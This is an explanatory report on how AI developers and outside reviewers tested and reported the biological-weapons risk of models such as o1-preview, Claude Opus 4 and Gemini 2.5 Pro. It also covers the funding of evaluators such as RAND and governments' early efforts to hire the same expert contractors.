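The best-documented dispute about a developer's reporting concerns o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI rated the model's weapons risk Medium rather than High, arguing that o1-preview could help experts but could not replace the laboratory skills that novices lack.

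OpenAI and Los Alamos were developing a laboratory test of that claim, but OpenAI released the model before the test was finished. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Luca Righetti, later a senior author on the eight-week laboratory trial, examined them that autumn and concluded that they did not support OpenAI's claim.

| Test | Subject | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
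| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 74.5% for a near-final version, 81% for the final one | About 79%, with internet access |
| Gryphon's test | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% for a near-final version | No score in the system card |
| Cloning Scenarios | Predicting the results of multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% for a near-final version | About 60%, with specialist software |

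Righetti argues that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. For example, a model that can't find an error in a written procedure on a multiple-choice test probably can't guide a beginner through real laboratory work. If the model passes, the test can't rule out that it could give such guidance.

The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, while experts who could search the internet scored 79%. The gap of about two points is effectively a tie, because with 108 questions chance would typically move a score by about four points. OpenAI reported the model's score but not the experts', which the test's creators at FutureHouse had already published. Without the experts' score, a reader might easily have concluded that the model fell short.

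Gryphon's test was harder to interpret because nobody outside the project knew how well people did on it. Specialist questions also often have disputed answers. Righetti pointed out that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of science questions written to resist web searches, had uncontroversial answers. If Gryphon's questions had similar problems, he thought, the score of 69% might already match an expert's.

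o1-preview clearly trailed experts only on Cloning Scenarios, where guessing would have scored 20%. But that test was meant to measure how useful a model is to professional biologists, and its questions may be harder than anything an attacker needs to solve, so a model could fail it and still help a novice. The experts also had software that o1-preview lacked, but similar tools had no clear effect on the model's score when the US AI Safety Institute provided them a month later.

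All three tests also measured the model working alone. Righetti noted that novices in an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers had scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, even though OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, but the comparison is still a reason to doubt that a model's own score shows how much it can help someone.

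None of this showed that o1-preview could help a novice build a weapon, and Righetti did not claim that it did. Ho and Berg later identified a limit on what a high ProtocolQA score means. The test uses published procedures with planted errors, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions. The creator of a similar test, BioLP-Bench, replied to Righetti that the two tests gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o scored five points more than an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProtocolQA (53% against 48%), but more than twice as much on BioLP-Bench (17% against 7.1%). At least one of the tests was apparently measuring something other than general skill at fixing experiments.

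OpenAI supplied much of the missing information that December in its system card for the full o1 model. The median expert had scored 57% on Gryphon's test. If the marking was comparable, o1-preview's 69% was well above a typical expert's score, and Righetti's suspicion was right. OpenAI also replaced the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA with a harder one that required written answers. The full o1 model scored below the median scientist on this version, which supported OpenAI's claim about novices better than the original had.

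This does not reflect badly on Gryphon, which had written a test that could have revealed a striking result. Readers missed it because OpenAI published the model's score without a human score to compare it with. Developers that publish less are harder to criticise, and Righetti gave OpenAI credit for publishing enough detail for him to check its reasoning, which other companies had not done.

### Reviews of several developers

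Two systematic reviews in 2025 found similar gaps elsewhere. Ho and Berg looked at eight companies for Epoch AI and found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk. Anthropic reported ten such tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, in a shorter section than its section for o1.

Ho and Berg also thought that, even with full reporting, a low score was good evidence that a model added little danger, but a high score was ambiguous. The tests barely covered the need for hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, two of the main reasons to doubt that a model could help an amateur. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4 because the tests could not rule the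 danger out.

The second review used STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological ability, including how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, how well people did and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM assesses only the report, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

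Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. They counted the criteria that each developer had met, at least partly, for each test:

| Model and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, written version of ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3, long written questions from Gryphon and OpenAI | 8 of 22 |
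| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria do not apply to every test. The two o3 results suggest that readers learn less about a private test written with a contractor than about one based on a public test, whose original paper they can also look up.

Of the 23 criteria that applied across the three reports, 16 had been fully or partly met by at least one developer. None had met the other seven. No developer gave an example question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated exactly which results would have led it to a different conclusion.

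Google also omitted human scores, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Anthropic did include human scores for that test, so the problem with the o1-preview card had been only partly fixed.

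A small change in format could also hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as o1. When SecureBio used its stricter recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 system card came out.

Reed and colleagues acknowledged that their scoring involved judgement. They sent draft assessments to the companies and examined only three reports, all from developers that already published more than most. The standard appeared after those reports, so the counts can't show whether developers ignored it.

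The critics are also a small circle. Righetti co-wrote both STREAM papers, and Ho and Berg thanked him for feedback on theirs. Two of the eight people who wrote the standard worked at SecureBio, which licenses tests to the developers whose reports would be judged against it. Anyone can check the counts against the published reports, but these overlaps make the reviews less independent of one another than they look.

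### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. This decision was harder to check because it depended more on expert opinion than on scores. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and agreed that the decision was probably right, but criticised how Anthropic had reached it.

One criticism was that an automated test of RNA sequence design might have underestimated the model. Anthropic told human participants to spend up to two or three hours on the task, but limited the model to one million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. MCNAIR estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources and asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger budget.

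MCNAIR was most concerned about the lack of outside checks. Anthropic had given third parties a nearly final version of the model to review other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons. The experts who tested the model for Anthropic can judge the answers they saw, but an outside reviewer also has to judge whether Anthropic drew the right conclusion from all the evidence, including what it kept private.

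Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's decisions on both Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1, but the two decisions needed different amounts of evidence. Uncertainty was enough to justify adding safeguards to Opus 4, which went against Anthropic's commercial interest. Finding that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the next threshold was convenient for the company, and that kind of decision most needs an independent check.

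### RAND's donors

The most heated argument about money concerns RAND, although no developer paid for its attack-planning study. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, made gifts to RAND including $14 million for biosecurity and $5.5 million for work on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. The foundation let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend all three gifts.

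That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Schreckinger noted that Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting where other RAND employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement Moskovitz supports, which gives great weight to the risk of AI destroying humanity.

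Members of Congress took up the complaint when the US standards agency, NIST, was considering research partners for AI safety. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that they urged NIST to hold grant recipients to normal scientific standards. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote that the executive order had adopted all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before. The order required developers to report the results of their safety tests, so RAND, which tested models, had helped write rules that made testing more important.

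Cruz also objected to RAND's links with AI companies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Matheny as one of the trust's first five trustees, who can appoint members of the company's board, though Anthropic set up the trust so that they would have no financial stake in the company. Cruz exaggerated when he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but there was a financial connection. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

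RAND responded that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. RAND also has many other funders. In the 2025 financial year it received $32.2 million from all foundations, compared with $55.7 million from the US Air Force and $47.1 million from the Army, according to its *How We're Funded*. Private companies provided only $2.9 million. But these totals are a poor guide to how its AI work is funded, because donors support much of the research at RAND's centre for AI and security.

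Both sides may be right. Bordelon himself understood that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted studied. A donor can influence policy without interfering with any findings, by funding research on some subjects and not others. The Washington Examiner added that donors often support people who already agree with them. RAND's failure to find any benefit from models supports its claim that donors do not dictate results, but it doesn't address the complaint about which questions get asked.

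Open Philanthropy's money also reached many of the other people involved in testing. It gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Georgetown centre that employed two of the GPT-4 testers, Heather Frase and Andrew Lohn. It funded two of the three tests in the o1-preview dispute, and it employed Righetti when he criticised OpenAI's use of them. Righetti disclosed both facts. If philanthropy replaced developers' money, the field would therefore depend less on the companies but more on one foundation.

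### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Developers defend their silence mainly by arguing that openness could help attackers. This is a good reason to keep questions and answers private. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, says the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous data. But the risk does not justify leaving out the average score of human experts, which would not help anyone make a weapon. OpenAI did publish the scores for Gryphon's test.

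Reporting human scores is the remedy with the clearest evidence, because it has changed how readers should interpret results for both o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also takes little work when the scores already exist.

Blind grading, as in OpenAI's study with Gryphon, protects only the comparison between people with and without a model, whoever pays the graders. It doesn't fix poorly chosen questions or a threshold set too high, and it can't help when experts question a model and give their opinion, as Signature Science's experts did for o1.

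Some testers now publish their own reports and state the terms on which they worked. For every assessment, SecureBio follows written principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the model to perform at its best, but SecureBio kept control of the method. It reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused more than 90%. Publishing an unflattering result about a developer it works with is better evidence of a firm's independence than the firm's own statement, which proves little.

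Outsiders can also review a developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. Anthropic gave METR private material about the risk of its models automating research, and METR still concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That review was not about biology, but MCNAIR cited a similar SecureBio review of a recent Anthropic risk report and recommended such reviews for every major model. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, asking outsiders to check its method for estimating the worst an attacker could do with the model. It changed the method in response and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

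These examples show that developers sometimes allow criticism to be published. They can't show how often, because any report a developer blocked would be missing from the count. McCaslin and colleagues propose a partial solution for sensitive details, in which the developer shows those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which publicly confirms what it saw.

Changing who pays is the least tested idea. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum. Testers would no longer depend on the company whose model they were judging, though they would still depend on the industry. The closest thing to a trial of this idea is the eight-week laboratory study, which the Forum helped fund. The study found no significant benefit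 from models as its main result, which suited the developers. But it also reported weaker signs that models had helped, and a calculation showing how easily it could have missed a real effect.

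## Could the experts have worked for governments instead?

Many of the experts already worked for governments. Gryphon and Signature Science had worked for the US government for years before AI developers hired them, and RAND does defence research for the US military. In September 2023, the British government began paying Gryphon to study language models. Hiring the experts cost little by government standards, and their work for developers did not stop them from helping officials. Until mid-2023, the main things governments lacked were access to unreleased models and an office responsible for testing AI models.

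### Government work before and after 2023

Casagrande, who founded Gryphon, started out as a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq before the 2003 war. He led the UN's biological analysis laboratories there, according to CSIS, a US policy institute.

Gryphon's best-known government project was about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. In October 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this research. In March 2015, the National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon $1.1 million to weigh the risks against the benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon finished its 1,001-page report that December.

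Casagrande (2015), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, told the government's biosecurity advisers that 14 Gryphon staff would work with eight people from two subcontractors, one of which was Signature Science. Gryphon and Signature Science, which both helped OpenAI test o1 in 2024, had therefore worked together for the government nine years earlier. They had also jointly assessed the risks of a federal laboratory for dangerous animal diseases. Gryphon had worked on the national medical stockpile and on federal guidance for companies that sell custom DNA.

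For the 2015 study, Casagrande planned to compare what hostile groups could do using existing pathogens and literature with what gain-of-function research would add. He also wanted to know whether a need for tacit knowledge would keep some groups from using the results. Developers later made the same kind of comparison to measure the uplift from language models, so Gryphon had probably worked out a good part of its method at public expense, eight years before Anthropic approached it.

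One part of that approach, estimating what attackers wanted and could do, was harder to do for a private client because Gryphon needed data from intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Casagrande noted that such analysis typically relies on classified data.

Gryphon continued to seek government work after developers hired it. In October 2023, Rush pitched the firm to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. She offered specialists who had red-teamed popular language models and could classify the threats in their fields. Gryphon's clients for its work on model misuse already included the US government and a "G7 government", most likely Britain, which had signed a contract with the firm a month earlier. Gryphon's project on vaccine misinformation was for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal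 health agency.

Signature Science describes its clients as defence, intelligence and homeland security organisations. In 2018 it won a $2.3 million contract from IARPA, as Intelligence Community News reported. The US Air Force and Army are major funders of RAND.

On 29 April 2024, Deloitte, a much larger government contractor, announced that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's specialists would join its staff (Deloitte, 2024). It presented the purchase mostly as a way to serve US federal agencies, with AI safety as one of several attractions.

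### The test tubes at the White House

Gryphon's findings reached the US government before they became public. In April 2023, two months after the firm started working with developers, Casagrande briefed officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. (Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* gives the month.) He brought a dozen test tubes holding the unassembled ingredients for a pathogen that a chatbot had suggested.

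Press accounts differ on who prepared the box. A Bloomberg article, quoted by the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) in *Biological weapons from AI?*, reported that Esvelt, the MIT professor, bought the synthetic DNA, that Casagrande put the box together, and that the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude. Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reported that Esvelt consulted ChatGPT, filled the tubes and packed the box himself, and that a colleague took it to the meeting. The colleague was presumably Casagrande. The two men may have used different chatbots, since Casagrande was testing Claude at the time.

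The box was more persuasive than informative. The DNA was not infectious, and turning it into a virus would have taken technical laboratory work. The buyer was a genetic engineer at a famous university, so the purchase was weak evidence of what a stranger could obtain. One demonstration also could not show whether a search engine would have given equally good advice. Chemjobber was unimpressed and thought university libraries would probably be a much larger source of useful information for someone who wanted to make a weapon.

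But the briefing is good evidence that a developer's contractor could talk to officials. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his findings. By July, Anthropic was also holding its own briefings and trying out a process for companies and others to report such risks to one another.

OpenAI later did something similar on a larger scale. In July 2025 it invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters to discuss using AI for biological defence. In 2026 it held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Officials who depend on briefings learn only what the company and its contractors choose to tell them, and cannot ask the model their own questions.

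### Britain hires the same firms

The British government decided to run its own tests. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests to avoid the risk of "AI companies marking their own homework".

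The Taskforce's first partners included RAND, ARC Evals and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. In October it announced contracts with Gryphon and two AI companies, Faculty and Advai. According to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), one aim was to study how AI systems "can improve human capabilities in specialised fields", an effect known as uplift. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register, describes Gryphon's task more optimistically, as identifying how language models could "drive rapid progress in the life sciences".

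Several of these partners had links to developers: Gryphon and ARC Evals had already tested models for them, and Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits project, had worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of its programming model, Codex.

The government, as the neutral third party, was therefore buying some of its knowledge from the same small group as the companies. It could still choose what to test and draw its own conclusions, which made its work more independent than a developer's. But if Gryphon was wrong about how a biological attack would unfold, the error could now affect both the developers' tests and the government's.

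The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and kept hiring developers' suppliers. It gave Gryphon a second contract in January 2024 and hired FutureHouse, whose questions OpenAI later adapted for o1. Pattern Labs started work on hacking tests for the institute in February 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024), a year before Anthropic credited the firm's tests in a system card.

The US government took longer to hire one of these firms specifically for AI testing. In October 2025, ten months after OpenAI published Signature Science's ratings of o1, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) chose the firm for a basic ordering agreement covering chemical and biological risks from AI. This type of agreement sets the terms for future orders but does not guarantee any.

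### Was the experts' time scarce?

Working for developers could have kept the experts from working for governments only if they had too little time for both. Governments would also have needed an office with the money and mandate to hire them, access to unreleased models, and experts whose contracts with developers left them free to help.

The number of hours was small compared with a full-time working year, which is about 2,000 hours. Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed earned $100 an hour, and the table applies that rate to two other projects as well.

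| Project | Expert hours | Full-time working years | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 testers, all subjects | 500 to 2,000 | 0.25 to 1 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Anthropic's first biosecurity project | 150 | 0.08 | $15,000 |
| RAND's 45 testers | Up to 3,600 | Up to 1.8 | Up to $360,000 |
| Total | Up to 5,750 | Up to 2.9 | Up to $575,000 |

Even at the highest estimates, three people working full time for a year could have worked all these hours. The GPT-4 hours also covered many other subjects, so even less time went to catastrophic risks.

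However, these figures leave out much of the cost, including the time Gryphon spent writing questions and the work of RAND's judges and of the engineers who built Anthropic's secure interface. They also exclude the decades the experts had spent learning their subjects. An academic might accept $100 an hour, but a consulting firm also has to pay for its offices, managers and idle weeks. A government would also have to pay for at least some of the work again whenever a much better model appeared.

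Gryphon's second British contract better indicates what a government would have paid. It began at $334,523 and grew to $501,785 for 12 weeks in early 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2024). The final amount is two and a half times the highest estimate for the GPT-4 testers' fees. If we guess that Gryphon charged $250 an hour, the money would have paid for about 2,000 hours, or four people working full time for those 12 weeks.

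The number of qualified people was probably a tighter limit than their hours. RAND had relied on Gryphon for many of its testers, and the British government bought the firm's services without a competition. Its explanation, in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), was that they "can only be supplied by Gryphon Scientific LLC, owing to technical reasons". (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the institute.)

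Officials need a reason of this kind to skip a competition, and the institute was in a hurry, so the stated reason does not prove scarcity. Entries in Contracts Finder (2023) and the same register show that the department had also hired Faculty and Advai directly, citing a "unique capability" in both cases.

Suppliers did bid when the government invited them to. Four competed in 2024 for a £400,000 contract to build automated chemistry and biology tests, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Three competed for the £950,000 contract in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), which covered questions, rubrics, experts' scores for comparison and expert grading. Deloitte's London firm won both contracts, but Deloitte's US consulting business was the one that had bought Gryphon, so it is unclear whether former Gryphon staff did the work.

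Expertise in hacking was easier to find by then. In July 2025, 18 suppliers bid for a contract worth up to £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). But competitive bidding took time. Contracts Finder (2025) shows that bidding for a set of hacking uplift studies closed in August 2024, but RAND Europe did not start the £692,955 project until January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI released both o1-preview and o1.

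Specialists in biological weapons were few in 2023, but there is little sign that working for developers left them without time for governments. Gryphon worked for several developers and at least two governments in the same year, and in March 2024 it had enough capacity to extend its British contract by four weeks.

### Who had the money and the mandate?

Governments could easily afford the experts. The British government signed at least seven contracts for AI testing and related research between September 2023 and February 2024. After extensions, they were worth about £2 million in total, or 2% of the Taskforce's original funding.

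| Supplier | Dates | Final value | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | September to November 2023 | £487,325 | AI safety research |
| Trail of Bits | September to October 2023 | £406,100 | Tests of hacking ability |
| Gryphon | September to November 2023 | £52,776 | Language models in the life sciences |
| Advai | September to November 2023 | £122,870 | AI safety research |
| Gryphon | January to April 2024 | £392,487 | Research for the institute's safety programmes |
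| Pattern Labs | February to April 2024 | £293,151 | Hacking tests, safeguards and advice |
| FutureHouse | February to April 2024 | £235,084 | Biology tests for models that use tools |

According to Contracts Finder (2023), Trail of Bits received nearly eight times as much for six weeks of work on hacking tests as Gryphon did for its first two-month contract, which was for biological expertise.

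Experts would have found it easier to get government money for this work than to find an agency with a mandate for it. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it was building the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. If that is right, no G7 government had such a team when OpenAI tested GPT-4 between August 2022 and March 2023. A health or defence agency could have hired Gryphon to study language models in 2022, but it would first have had to decide that the subject was its responsibility.

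No single federal agency in the United States has ever been responsible for biosecurity. In 2022 Gryphon called for a national agency for biorisk management because the mix of federal, state and local rules left major gaps, according to The Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*.

By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, coordinating the agencies involved and advising senior officials on the science. The team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office in 2025. At times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to three former officials quoted anonymously by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field and a part-timer from RAND.

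The administration also revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for stronger biological safeguards. It closed a health-security unit at the National Security Council and removed all the staff from the White House pandemic office, leaving fewer people at the White House who could judge developers' warnings about their models. Even when a contractor supplies a test, officials have to decide what to ask for and whether to believe the results.

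The administration was trying to rebuild by the summer of 2026. It had revived the pandemic office that spring as Ebola spread in Africa, and it was reportedly starting a biosecurity initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A White House official called Biden-era policy inadequate and said the administration was strengthening it, but did not address the staff losses. A former White House expert thought the cuts had left the administration unable to make policy with "staying power".

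### Could a government get the models?

The British government had experts under contract before it had secured all the access it wanted. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models. At the end of October the Taskforce was still working to secure this access, and Gryphon's first contract had only three weeks left. Gryphon may have done much of its work under that contract on models that anyone could use. By its third progress report, after almost eight months of operation, the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release.

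The Taskforce also needed people who could run the tests. When Ian Hogarth became its chair in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. He wrote that persuading leading AI researchers to join was the Taskforce's hardest challenge so far, because "we can't compete on compensation". Hogarth (2023) reported that by late October the Taskforce's researchers had a combined 150 years of experience. UK AISI reported that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers after nearly a year. Hogarth reported no similar trouble finding people who knew about biology or hacking.

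US testers depended on the companies' goodwill for longer. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee that developers could voluntarily report their safety tests to CAISI but no federal law required them to. She asked Congress to give CAISI the resources to track what language models could do in biology. In spring 2026 the administration became more interested in overseeing unreleased models, after a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks. OpenAI was offering officials a special version of GPT for biological defence.

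A government could have learned a lot from public models in the meantime. Anyone could pay to use GPT-4 from March 2023, so an agency could have hired Gryphon to put its questions to the public version. But the model would have refused to answer some of them, and officials would have learned about any danger only after the public already had access to the model.

### Did developers' contracts get in the way?

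Gryphon's contract with Anthropic is not public, but the firm's behaviour suggests that the contract allowed a good deal of government work. While working for developers, Gryphon briefed the White House, advertised its services to IARPA, signed a contract with Britain and gave evidence to the Senate. Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Dance, yet he gave the New York Times examples of dangerous answers from both companies' chatbots.

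The known restrictions mostly concern information. Casagrande described his statement to senators as a summary of "what can be shared publicly", and the contract terms OpenAI released in 2025 restrict what assessors can do with confidential material. Terms like these would let a firm test models for a government but might stop it from reusing questions it had written for a developer. The government would then have to pay for a second set, or the firm would have to negotiate.

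### Was expertise or access the missing piece?

Governments could have bought the expertise. Britain's first contract with Gryphon cost about $66,000 at the exchange rate used in the second contract, roughly a fifth of the lowest salary that Anthropic later advertised for a biosecurity scientist. Anthropic said in July 2023 that there was "already a wealth of expertise within national security communities" to help build threat models and tests. The clearest example is nuclear weapons, where the state holds classified knowledge that contractors cannot sell.

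An early purchase would also have changed who controlled the tests. If a government had commissioned Gryphon's questions in 2022, it could have tested every company's models on the same questions and compared the results. The developers' separate, mostly private tests did not allow that comparison.

But experts would have needed access to an unreleased model to find out what it could do. Casagrande had worked on biological threats for two decades, yet he was "surprised and dismayed" by how much the models could tell him once he had access. The Taskforce's experience in late 2023 also suggests that biosecurity experts were easier to hire than AI researchers, and that its agreements with companies took longer than its contracts with outside firms.

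Access was therefore the main obstacle to testing models before release, while a lack of official interest better explains how little governments did with models that were already public. Early access may also have been easier to get than it looks. OpenAI had given early access to GPT-4 to dozens of outsiders, and even to a helpful customer. A government that had asked in 2022, and had offered to send people who knew about weapons, might well have got access too.
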